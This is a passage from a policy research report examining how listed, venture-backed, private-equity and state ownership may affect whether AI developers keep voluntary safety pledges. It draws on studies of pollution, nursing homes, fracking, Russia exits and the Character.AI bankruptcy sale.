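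The gap was widest in energy, infrastructure, manufacturing and other high-emission sectors, where the earlier comparison found that targets covered 77 percent of listed companies' revenue and 14 percent of private companies' revenue. Only four of the private companies with a target had a plan for meeting it, according to Inquirer's *World’s biggest private firms lag behind listed peers in setting emissions targets*. The tracker's full report, *A Distinctly Private Pursuit* (2024), again rated private companies very poor on published plans and openness about carbon credits.

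John Lang, who leads the tracker, told The Japan Times (2024) that private companies lagged because they faced less pressure from markets and the public, and because regulation was missing. This visibility explanation is plausible for targets, which companies can easily announce and investors can look up. But the figures are simple counts that don't adjust for country or industry, and large private companies may be concentrated in countries or industries where few companies of any kind set targets.

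Even combined, these counts and the emissions data don't show that listed companies promise more and then do less. Shive and Forster studied US companies up to 2016, while the tracker covered the world's largest companies in 2022 and 2024, and neither followed a company from its promise to its later emissions. Even a study that did so would need to account for listed companies that meet their targets by selling dirty plants to private buyers.

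A published safety framework is AI's closest equivalent to a net zero target, so the climate evidence gives some reason to expect that listed developers are more likely than unlisted ones to publish one.

### Which companies left Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western companies with Russian factories faced a choice closer to the one a pause pledge would create. They could stay and face public criticism, or leave and sell their assets for far less than they had been worth. Renault sold its Moscow car plant for one ruble, and by July 2023 the Russian government was demanding a discount of at least half the market value from any seller based in an "unfriendly" country.

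*The exodus of Western manufacturing corporations from Russia* (Gurkov, Filinov and Saidov, 2024) tracked 280 factories that foreign corporations had built in Russia between 2012 and 2019. In 2022, 28 percent of them changed hands. The rate was 36 percent for factories with family-owned parent companies and 24 percent for the rest.

Gurkov and colleagues think the difference was due to factory size, rather than family owners having stronger consciences or fewer shareholders to answer to. Nearly half of the factories with family-owned parents had assets below €20 million, compared with 27 percent of those owned by public corporations, and small factories were much easier to sell. More than half of the smallest ones, with assets under €5 million, found a new owner that year, compared with 15 percent of those worth over €300 million, which few local buyers could afford even at a steep discount.

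*Self-interest over ethics*, another study of how firms responded to the invasion, also found that ownership played a minor role. Companies with a lot of business in Russia put protecting it first, and family ownership and control made little difference. Naumov (2023), in a student thesis, argues instead that ownership structure mattered and that companies with institutional investors were more likely to leave. The thesis deserves some weight, but less than the other two studies.

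Pajuste and Toniolo (2022), in *Corporate Response To The War In Ukraine*, concluded that public pressure could change companies' decisions but fell mainly on large, well-known companies. Large listed companies therefore tended to face the most criticism, but they also owned the factories that were hardest to sell. A simple comparison of exit rates cannot separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the hard-to-sell factories. AI developers would face a similar mixture, because the most famous ones have the most to lose in reputation from a broken pledge and usually also the most revenue at stake in a delay.

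### Short-term profits or visibility?

Shive and Forster tried to explain the gap in emissions by comparing listed companies with one another. If pressure for quick profits causes pollution, companies whose shares react most strongly to earnings news should emit more. They did, but the link disappeared when the researchers controlled for their other measures of ownership and governance.

Companies did not pollute less when their managers were hard to dismiss, even though such managers should also feel less pressure. Emissions were no lower at companies with a staggered board, where only some of the directors face election each year, or with a poison pill, a defense against hostile takeovers. Companies that guaranteed their executives a large payout if they lost their jobs in a takeover seem to have emitted more.

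Visibility did not explain emissions any better. Older companies, which the public presumably knows better, were no cleaner than young ones. Some private companies have to file the same annual reports as listed ones, usually because they have sold bonds to the public. These companies emitted more than twice as much as private companies that did not file. Many of them were large energy producers, so filing probably did not cause the higher emissions, but there is no sign that it reduced them.

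Short-term profit pressure and visibility each explain part of the evidence. Profit pressure fits the lower emissions of independent companies, the slower growth in toxic releases at private plants, and the similarity between listed companies and those backed by private equity funds, which also plan to sell. Visibility fits the net zero targets and the cleaner air on visiting days. Managers at the Shenzhen factories appear to have responded to both, running their filters below capacity to save money and turning them up because the owners were coming.

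The two are compatible if visibility mainly affects conduct that outsiders can see, and profit pressure affects the rest. A listed AI developer would then be likely to publish its safety framework on time and do well in announced tests. It would be more tempted to cut corners on work that outsiders can't check, for example by having staff spend less time looking for dangerous abilities before a release. This is an inference from factories, and it applies less to founder-controlled developers.

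### Share prices after a broken promise

Investor scrutiny can discipline a company only if investors react when it breaks its word. Their reaction to greenwashing, in which a company claims to be greener than it is, is a rough guide to how they might react to a broken safety pledge. In *Greenwashing and market value of firms*, Xu, Tse and colleagues examined 121 news stories since 2015 that accused listed companies of greenwashing. Over the seven trading days around each story, the company's shares did 1.38 percent worse on average than the researchers' model predicted. The median shortfall was only 0.28 percent, so a few large losses raised the average.

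For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.28 percent is still $2.8 billion. Whether losing that much would deter misconduct depends on who makes the decision. Shareholders bear the loss in proportion to their stakes, and a founder with a secure majority of the votes may choose to accept it.

The details have mixed implications for AI developers. Companies with high ratings for environmental and social conduct lost more, perhaps because investors had believed them. Investors might therefore punish a developer that built its reputation on safety more severely than one that never claimed much. But manufacturers accounted for the losses. Service companies showed no significant reaction, and selling access to an AI model is closer to a service. European companies, which made up half the sample, showed no significant reaction either. Only two of the 121 stories concerned companies listed in the United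 States, where most of the listed AI developers trade.

The best-known market reactions to AI failures concerned products. On February 8, 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, more than 7 percent, after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in promotional material. Microsoft had presented its AI search engine the day before, so the drop probably reflected fear that Google was falling behind. In February 2024, Alphabet's shares fell by about 4 percent in a day after the company suspended the Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people. Some of those pictures had been historically inaccurate. Both declines are single-day movements, not adjusted for the rest of the market.

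Neither case involved a broken safety pledge. The Bard episode could even discourage listed developers from delaying a model for extra tests, since investors punished Google for appearing slow as well as for being wrong, and such a delay may also look slow.

Reliably estimating how safety incidents affect share prices would require many cases, and three of the six listed developers began trading only in 2026. At Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, the AI developer is one part of a much larger business, so even a serious incident might barely affect the parent company's share price.

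### Shareholder votes on AI

Investors have also used shareholder proposals to press companies about AI. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. The proposal received about 21 percent of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and similar proposals received about 17 percent at Meta and 18 percent at Alphabet at their 2024 annual meetings.

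Those totals make shareholders at the three companies look about equally uninterested. But Microsoft has one vote per share, while founders control the outcome at the other two. Suppose founders hold a fraction f of the votes and oppose a proposal, and that T is its share of the total. If everyone votes, support among the other shareholders is

T / (1 − f)

Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so 17 percent support overall means roughly 44 percent support among other shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 51 percent at Alphabet, so outside support there was around 37 percent. Both estimates of outside support are probably too low, because some small shareholders don't vote, which makes the founders' share of the votes cast even larger.

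| Company | Total support | Founders' share of votes | Estimated support from other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2023) | 21% | None | 21% |
| Alphabet (2024) | 18% | 51% | 37% |
| Meta (2024) | 17% | 61% | 44% |

Outside investors backed the proposal most strongly at Meta, where they had the least chance of winning. They may have trusted Meta less on false information because of its history with social media. Voting in favor is also an easy way to protest when it cannot change the result. Dual-class shares therefore hide a good deal of discontent at Meta and Alphabet. But at Microsoft, where ordinary shareholders have full voting rights and no founder controls the outcome, almost four-fifths of the votes still went against the proposal.

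The proposals were also modest, calling only for a report. Shareholder resolutions of this kind are normally advisory, so a board may ignore one that passes. An investor who supports more disclosure about false information might still object to a delay that costs the company a quarter's revenue.

Outsiders cannot win such a vote at Anthropic either. The founders hold a narrow majority, so a proposal they opposed would fail with 49.9 percent of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it.

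## Venture capital and private equity as owners

Venture capital and private equity funds raise money from pension funds, university endowments and other investors, and pay their managers roughly a fifth of the profits. Managers of a fund that owns an unlisted company have no daily share price to worry about, but they usually aim to return investors' money within about ten years. They care much more about what a future buyer will pay for the company than about what happens to it afterward. Venture funds look for a few enormous successes, while private equity funds mostly buy established businesses and try to make them more profitable, so the two have different reasons to keep or break a safety pledge.

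### Venture investors and risk

Most startups return little or nothing, so a venture fund depends on one or two very large successes. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 startups. A startup with a cautious strategy triples the investment. One with an aggressive strategy has a 10 percent chance of returning 50 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. If all 20 are cautious, the fund ends up with $300 million. If all 20 are aggressive, it can expect $500 million, with a 12 percent chance of losing everything. The fund will probably prefer the aggressive strategy, while a founder with only one company might not.

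Suppose extra safety tests would delay one of the aggressive startups and lower its chance of success from 10 to 8 percent. The expected value of the fund's stake would then fall from $25 million to $20 million. The fund would make more money on average by skipping the tests, unless that carried more than a 20 percent risk of a disaster that destroyed the company, because the calculation counts only the fund's own losses and not the harm to other people.

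In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), the law professors Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue that venture investors persuade founders to take risks. In return, investors let founders sell some shares early, protect their jobs when the company struggles and limit the harm to them if it fails. The older view was that venture investors monitor and restrain founders.

Investors' need to sell their shares gives them some reason for caution. Before a listing, a company must describe its main risks in public documents, and the banks selling the shares look for problems that could expose them to lawsuits. An unresolved scandal can delay the listing or lower the price. Venture investors should therefore care more about a company's reputation as a sale approaches, and more about problems a buyer would discover than about those likely to stay hidden. But a startup may make its riskiest decisions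 years earlier, when few outsiders are paying attention.

The largest AI developers only partly fit this description. Some investors have put billions of dollars into a single developer, so they can't treat its failure as one small loss among many. Much of the money came from technology companies, which have their own reasons to invest.

### Private equity and debt

Private equity funds often buy companies through leveraged buyouts, in which debt covers most of the price. Gupta, Howell and colleagues explain in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021) that funds typically keep a company for three to seven years and that a deal rarely succeeds if the business carries on as before.

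Suppose a fund buys a company that earns $100 million a year. It pays $1 billion, borrowing $700 million of it at 10 percent interest. After $70 million in interest, the company has $30 million left each year. A safety program that costs $20 million a year would take a fifth of earnings if the company had no debt, but it takes two-thirds of what is left after interest. If the next buyer will pay ten times annual earnings, canceling the program also adds $200 million to the sale price, provided the buyer doesn't notice or doesn't object.

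Debt also limits what the fund can lose. Suppose a shortcut would save the same company $30 million but carries a 5 percent risk of a disaster that leaves the company worthless. An owner without debt has $1 billion at stake, so the expected loss is $50 million and the shortcut isn't worth taking. The fund has only $300 million at stake, so its expected loss is $15 million, which is less than the shortcut saves.

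Lenders would bear much of the remaining loss, which gives them a reason to insist on caution. Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* studies a 1996 US law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up polluted property pledged as collateral. Companies whose lenders benefited from the law polluted more and cut their investment in pollution-control technology by 14.7 percent.

The nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare is an extreme example of the harm debt can do. The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought it in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, which gave its investors a substantial return and left ManorCare paying rent on them. The Washington Post found that care deteriorated after the sale. By 2018 ManorCare could no longer pay its rent and interest, and it went bankrupt.

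A strong interest in profit can also make a company safer. Funds often bring in better managers and pay for equipment that the previous owner could not afford. An owner who watches costs closely has good reason to prevent expensive accidents.

### Safety and quality after buyouts

The most worrying private equity study is about nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues used records from about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity funds acquired 1,674. They followed 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, and counted deaths during the stay and the following 90 days. Within the same homes, deaths rose by only about 2 percent after a buyout, but the homes had also begun admitting healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care.

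To correct for this, the researchers used the distance between patients and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and living close to a fund-owned one has little to do with how ill a person is. They estimated that going to a fund-owned home raised the death rate by 11 percent. About one in six patients died within the period, so the increase is roughly 18 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated 10 percent, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The journal version, by Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), reports the 11 percent figure.

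After buyouts, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3 percent fewer hours with each patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the most medical care, and care for the sickest patients seems to have stayed as good as before. The additional deaths were among relatively healthy patients. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell mainly at homes with large financial liabilities, which is consistent with the argument about debt.

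Funds did not choose nursing homes at random, so the result may not apply to homes they never considered buying. Other studies of the industry were less negative. Huang and Bowblis found little evidence of declining quality at five chains in Ohio, although they did not examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that buyouts improved staffing where nursing homes faced strong competition and worsened it elsewhere.

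Eaton, Howell and Yannelis found similar problems in higher education when they studied 88 private equity deals involving 994 schools. After buyouts, tuition and student debt rose, while graduation rates and graduates' earnings fell.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, by contrast, found that workplace injuries fell after private equity funds bought listed US companies. Those buyouts took the companies off the stock market, so the result counts against the idea that stock-market investors oversee companies better than a fund does. Bernstein and Sheen found that restaurants' health standards also improved after buyouts.

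Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, found both better and worse conduct within a single industry. The study covered 166,279 US oil and gas wells fracked between 2010 and 2021. Fracking involves pumping water and chemicals, some of them toxic, underground to crack the rock. Many companies had wells in several places, so Bellon could compare wells owned by the same company in the same year.

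Private equity ownership reduced the use of toxic chemicals by about 25 percent in states with above-median enforcement risk and by about 52 percent in states where most voters supported the Democratic Party, which Bellon treated as a sign of stricter regulation. Both figures are relative to wells in the remaining states.

Bellon then examined what happened when a threat of regulation disappeared. In 2015 the federal Bureau of Land Management adopted fracking rules for federal land and Native American reservations. A judge blocked the rules in 2016, and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. Until environmental groups and California challenged that decision in 2018, companies had little reason to expect new rules in those areas. Companies backed by private equity increased their use of toxic chemicals there by about 40 percent, relative to their wells elsewhere.

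The paper's emphasis changed between versions. Bellon (2021) reported an average 70 percent reduction in toxic chemicals, which suggests that private equity is generally good for the environment. The 2022 version stresses the difference between strict and lenient places. An earlier abstract by Bellon also reported that, after regulatory risk fell, companies polluted more only if their funds were far from selling them. That fits the prediction that funds become more careful as a sale approaches, though the 2022 summary no longer mentions this finding.

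### Legal liability or informed customers?

Bellon argues that legal liability explains why the studies disagree. A diner with food poisoning or an injured worker can make a clear legal claim against a company, and a profit-seeking owner will pay to prevent such claims. Gupta and colleagues put more weight on whether customers can judge quality. Patients and their families find it hard to compare nursing homes, and earlier research found that they hardly respond to published quality ratings. The government also pays most of the bill at rates that do not depend on quality.

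The table compares the two explanations. The column on legal pressure follows Bellon's classification, and the column on judging the danger is a rough assessment.

| Setting | People at risk | Can they judge the danger? | Legal pressure | Result under private equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Patients | Poorly | Weak | More deaths |
| Colleges | Students | Poorly | Weak | Worse outcomes |
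| Workplaces | Workers | Partly | Strong | Fewer injuries |
| Restaurants | Customers | Partly | Strong | Better health standards |
| Wells in strict states | Neighbors | Poorly | Strong | Fewer toxic chemicals |
| Wells after the rules were gone | Neighbors | Poorly | Weak | More toxic chemicals |

Legal pressure is consistent with all six results. The ability to judge danger is consistent with five, but it cannot explain why companies used fewer toxic chemicals in strict states, where neighbors presumably knew no more about the wells than those elsewhere.

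This supports the liability explanation only modestly. Bellon classified the other industries after their results were known, and nursing homes do face legal pressure from inspections and possible lawsuits by families. Liability also doesn't easily explain why staffing improved in competitive nursing-home markets but not in concentrated ones. Customers' choices probably matter when customers bear the harm, and liability matters more when other people do. US companies faced little regulatory risk for greenhouse gas emissions, which may be why Shive and Forster found that fund-owned companies emitted about as much as listed ones.

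These findings are discouraging for voluntary pledges about frontier AI. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities, and no law requires what a developer promises in a voluntary pledge. A private equity owner would probably make sure a developer followed any enforceable law, but look to cut spending on anything else it had promised. Nobody has tested this prediction on an AI developer.

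Liability also works only up to the value of a company's assets. *Private Profits, Public Risks* (2023), a report by the campaign group Private Equity Stakeholder Project with Public Citizen, estimated that nearly 2,700 private equity-backed wells on federal and tribal land could leave taxpayers with up to $384 million in cleanup costs. That figure is an upper limit from critics of the industry, but the problem is real, and an AI disaster could easily cost more than the developer was worth.

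### Private equity's role in AI

Private equity funds control none of the nine main developers, but they are important owners of the industry's data centers and customers. Blackstone bought the data center operator QTS in 2021, and KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners bought its competitor CyrusOne in 2022. Thoma Bravo and Vista Equity Partners own software companies that can build other firms' AI models into their products.

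Bellon's study suggests that financing without control has little effect on conduct. In a DrillCo, a private equity fund pays for wells in return for part of the wells' income but does not control the company that drills them. Companies did not use fewer toxic chemicals in high-risk states under these contracts. By analogy, a fund that rents data centers to a developer is unlikely to improve the developer's safety testing.

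The fund could still make a pause more expensive. A developer with long leases has to pay rent regardless of who owns it, even while it holds back a model until it has better safeguards. ManorCare similarly had to pay rent on buildings it had once owned.

### Misconduct at venture-backed companies

No study seems to isolate how venture ownership affects privacy violations, product safety or other legal breaches. This is harder to study than the effects of private equity buyouts because a nursing home, for example, has years of records from before a fund buys it, while venture investors usually arrive when a company is too young to have any. They also choose companies that are trying to grow unusually fast, and such companies might break more rules whoever funded them. Unlisted companies disclose little, so researchers may miss much of their misconduct.

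Legal scholars have mostly studied oversight. In *Private Company Lies* (2020), Elizabeth Pollman argues that large unlisted companies receive relatively light scrutiny for securities fraud, although their deceptions can harm employees and others as well as wealthy investors. Founders control much of the information, and investors who learn of a problem may prefer to keep it quiet until they can sell. If the company were listed, short sellers, who profit when the share price falls, could make money by exposing the problem.

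Theranos is the usual example of an investor-backed startup that sold an unsafe product. It gave patients unreliable blood tests, and investors valued it at about $9 billion before The Wall Street Journal began exposing its problems in 2015. But wealthy individuals and families supplied much of its money, so even this case provides little evidence about specialist venture funds.

### Character.AI

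Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and venture investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It was not a leading frontier developer, but it had made safety and privacy promises to millions of users, and its bankruptcy shows what can happen to such promises when an owner runs out of money.

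In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed the company's technology. According to press reports, Google paid about $2.7 billion, most of which went to Character.AI's shareholders, including its venture investors. In October the family of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that the 14-year-old had died by suicide after a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot. More lawsuits followed, and the company settled several in 2026. The venture investors were therefore paid before the main legal costs arrived.

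Legal pressure did affect the company's conduct. In 2025, after lawsuits over harm to minors, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This fits Bellon's argument about liability. But the restriction was voluntary, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warned that a future buyer could reverse it.

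Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims. This term is standard in US bankruptcy sales and protects buyers from the seller's debts.

The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

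Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI auction in December with $24.7 million in cash plus other benefits, for a total above $32 million, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). The money comes through Octave Fund I, which *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) describes as a venture fund and the buyer's sole owner. Disney separately won a $20 million license to some of the technology, but not the app or users' chats.

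Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's platform, which held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. California's attorney general said the company had promised users not to sell their data and that breaking this promise would violate federal and state law. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, warned that the buyer would have no duty to honor users' requests to delete their data. Oregon had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

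The contract the two companies signed on November 16, before the auction, did little to reassure the states. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that let the chats move without users' further consent and protected the buyer from claims over past conversations.

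The company offered more in its December 2 statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The table shows the status of each promise after the auction.

| Promise | Position after the auction |
|---|---|
| Not to sell users' data | Adults' accounts and chats go to the buyer with the platform |
| No open-ended chats for users under 18 | The November contract does not require the buyer to continue this |
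| No transfer of under-18s' accounts or data | Part of the sale terms, according to Character.AI |
| Maintain "high safety and privacy standards" | The buyer's stated commitment, with no matching duty in the November contract |

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts, and that the buyer will continue to run the platform. Even so, the buyer has strong reasons to cut costs, which include safety staff and age checks. Its cash payment equals only about three months of the losses Character.AI reported when it filed for bankruptcy.

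The states want the court to hold the buyer to Character.AI's original privacy commitments. Judge Brendan Shannon will consider the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

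## State ownership and state influence

A government that owns an AI developer can cover its losses for years, so the developer does not have to release a model early to pay its bills. Governments also own companies partly to pursue goals that private investors neglect, such as reliable electricity or cleaner air. State ownership could therefore make a safety pledge easier to keep.

State ownership could reduce the consequences of breaking a safety pledge. Customers of a state monopoly cannot switch to a competitor, judges may hesitate to rule against the government's own company, and in some countries journalists cannot safely criticize it. The government may also want the risky model released. Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI safety, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, judged that their immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth.

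Executives of state-owned companies do not always do what the government wants. *State-Owned Enterprises as Institutional Actors in Contemporary Capitalism and Beyond* argues that top managers have room to depart from the state's goals and can even influence the rules they work under. A company's managers may therefore ignore a safety pledge that a minister sincerely supports.

### Owner, investor, regulator and customer

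A state that controls a company can replace its directors. A state fund with a minority stake shares in the profits and may get a board seat, but other shareholders can usually outvote it. As a regulator, the state can fine or ban a company regardless of who owns it. As a customer, it can only take its business elsewhere, though that may seriously threaten a company that relies on government contracts. A government customer can also press a company to loosen its safety limits, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models.

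In China, the state can be both a company's regulator and its shareholder. In January 2023, a fund set up by the country's internet regulator bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. Chinese officials use such "golden shares" to gain a say in a company's decisions, so the size of the stake reveals little about their influence. They can also have influence without a stake. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report in January 2025, when the company still relied on the founder's hedge fund for money.

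### Evidence from pollution

In the broadest study of state ownership, *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021) compared environmental scores for 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. They generally counted a company as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25 percent of its votes. The scores run from 0 to 100 and rate each company against its industry worldwide.

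State-owned companies scored 7.6 points higher after the researchers adjusted for country, industry and year. Further adjustments for size, debt, profitability and other differences cut the gap to 3.3 points. Other kinds of large shareholder had no similar effect, so the result probably reflects something about governments and not just concentrated ownership. State-owned companies also improved by about 3 points more than others after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which suggests that governments passed some of the public's alarm on to the companies they owned.

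The scores rely on company reports, websites and news coverage, so a company could gain points by publishing more. They also count legal compliance, not only voluntary effort. State-owned companies did emit less carbon dioxide relative to their assets. Emissions are a better measure of conduct, but the researchers had emissions data for fewer than half of their observations.

The advantage was smaller at companies with more sales or assets abroad, and it disappeared when the owner was a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's money for profit. Governments seem to use their companies mainly to protect people at home. If so, a government might press a developer hard about a chatbot that could cause domestic unrest but care much less about a model that criminals could misuse overseas. A sovereign wealth fund may behave like any other investor.

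The gap also varies by region. An earlier version, Hsu, Liang and Matos (2018), used data through 2014 and found a gap of 5.2 points in the Asia-Pacific region but almost none in Europe. The estimate for Africa and the Middle East was slightly negative, but it came from few companies and was not statistically significant. The result therefore gives more reason for optimism about state ownership in China than in the Gulf.

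The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied how government-owned facilities in the US react when a regulator punishes them, as summarized in the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. They tracked monthly compliance with the Clean Water Act at 1,787 government-owned and 728 private facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Three-quarters of the government-owned facilities were municipal wastewater plants, and the rest included hospitals and power plants.

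Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while enforcement had no statistically significant effect at private facilities. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that managers of public facilities respond to pressures besides money, which could include embarrassment in front of voters or superiors. But municipal plants exceeded pollution limits more often than private facilities did, although they reported this more diligently.

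In this study, state and federal agencies regulated facilities that mostly belonged to cities. A ministry that both promotes and supervises an AI developer has less reason to be strict. Breaking a voluntary pledge is also not a violation that a regulator can punish.

In 2016, China's central government called for executives of state-owned companies to be held accountable for life for irregular investments and business decisions. Penalties range from public criticism and pay cuts to dismissal and industry bans, and can apply even after an executive leaves the company. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2025) uses the fact that provinces and cities adopted the system at different times to estimate its effect on listed companies in heavily polluting industries between 2013 and 2021.

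The system reduced a state-owned company's chance of committing an environmental violation in a given year by 2.8 percentage points, a large drop given that the average across the whole sample was 4.8 percent. The effect was stronger where courts were less efficient and where the largest shareholder had a smaller stake. China was also tightening environmental enforcement in those years, which may explain part of the drop, although the result held when Liu and colleagues controlled for year-to-year changes within each industry.

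The state owned these companies before and after the reform, so ownership alone cannot explain the improvement. The reform gave their executives a personal reason to avoid trouble. A state-owned AI developer might likewise keep a pledge if breaking it could end its chief executive's career, but the government would first have to decide that the pledge is worth enforcing.

### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

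Two of the original Seoul signatories have close ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. G42 is a technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Its shareholders include Microsoft and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon language models, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government.

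G42 kept its promise to publish a safety framework, releasing it on February 6, 2025, just before the deadline set for the French summit. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) described the framework as the culmination of the Seoul pledge. G42 consulted METR and SaferAI, another safety nonprofit. It also announced a governance board to oversee compliance, risk assessments and safeguards (G42, 2025).

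The Technology Innovation Institute, by contrast, had published no framework by late 2025. When it signed, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it would keep its models open-source (The National, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*, 2024). Testing before release is especially important for open-source models because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

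So the more fully state-owned of the two did less. Falcon's lower capabilities may be part of the reason, since the institute may see little need to plan for dangers its models do not yet pose, although it had promised such a plan. G42 also had more to gain from a good reputation abroad, because it sells to foreign customers and depends on American technology.

### State money in Chinese developers

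The Chinese government announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund in January 2025, and local governments have invested as well. In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Z.ai in return for minority stakes. Z.ai has since raised far more on the stock market, including about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) from a sale of new shares in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026).

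Mistral also has a minority state investor, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and like Z.ai it still had no safety framework in mid-2026. Both cases are consistent with Hsu and colleagues' finding that state funds investing for profit did not improve conduct, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them by that October. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed in Seoul, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The lab is a research institute, so it had less revenue to lose than a company selling access to its models.

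| Developer | State link | Signed in Seoul? | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Official as chairman; state fund among shareholders | Yes | Published February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Part of the Abu Dhabi government | Yes | None by late 2025 |
| Z.ai | Minority investments by city governments | Yes | None by mid-2026 |
| Mistral | Minority investment by a state bank | Yes | None by mid-2026 |
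| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed research institute | No | Published July 2025 |

### China's own safety commitments

Many more Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group guided by China's industry ministry, released safety commitments with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarizes the companies' promises to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks, and support safety research.

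Singer found that some of the language closely matched the Seoul text, but that the Chinese version put less emphasis on "red lines", the dangers a company must not allow. An expanded version from July 2025, reprinted in full in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), added a commitment to international cooperation and more on the misuse of frontier AI. Its commitments include testing models before release and setting "realistic" risk baselines, but not stopping if the tests go badly, so a company could keep all of them and still release a dangerous model.

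The alliance followed up in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments, and 22 had signed by January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, drafted the commitments and has an interest in presenting them as a success. Even so, 18 disclosures within about seven months is a better publication record than that of the Seoul signatories, though a list of good practices is easier to write than a framework with danger thresholds.

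Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments in July 2025. A reader replied under the article that the second round was a work plan companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed its progress on the first round. The July text supports the reader's account, since it presents the commitments as an initiative of a research network's members and describes work with the signatory companies as the next step. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had abandoned its pledge.

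### A kept promise or an obeyed order?

If a state-owned developer delayed a model for three months, outsiders would see the same delay whether the developer had found a danger and kept its pledge or an official had told it to wait until after an important political meeting.

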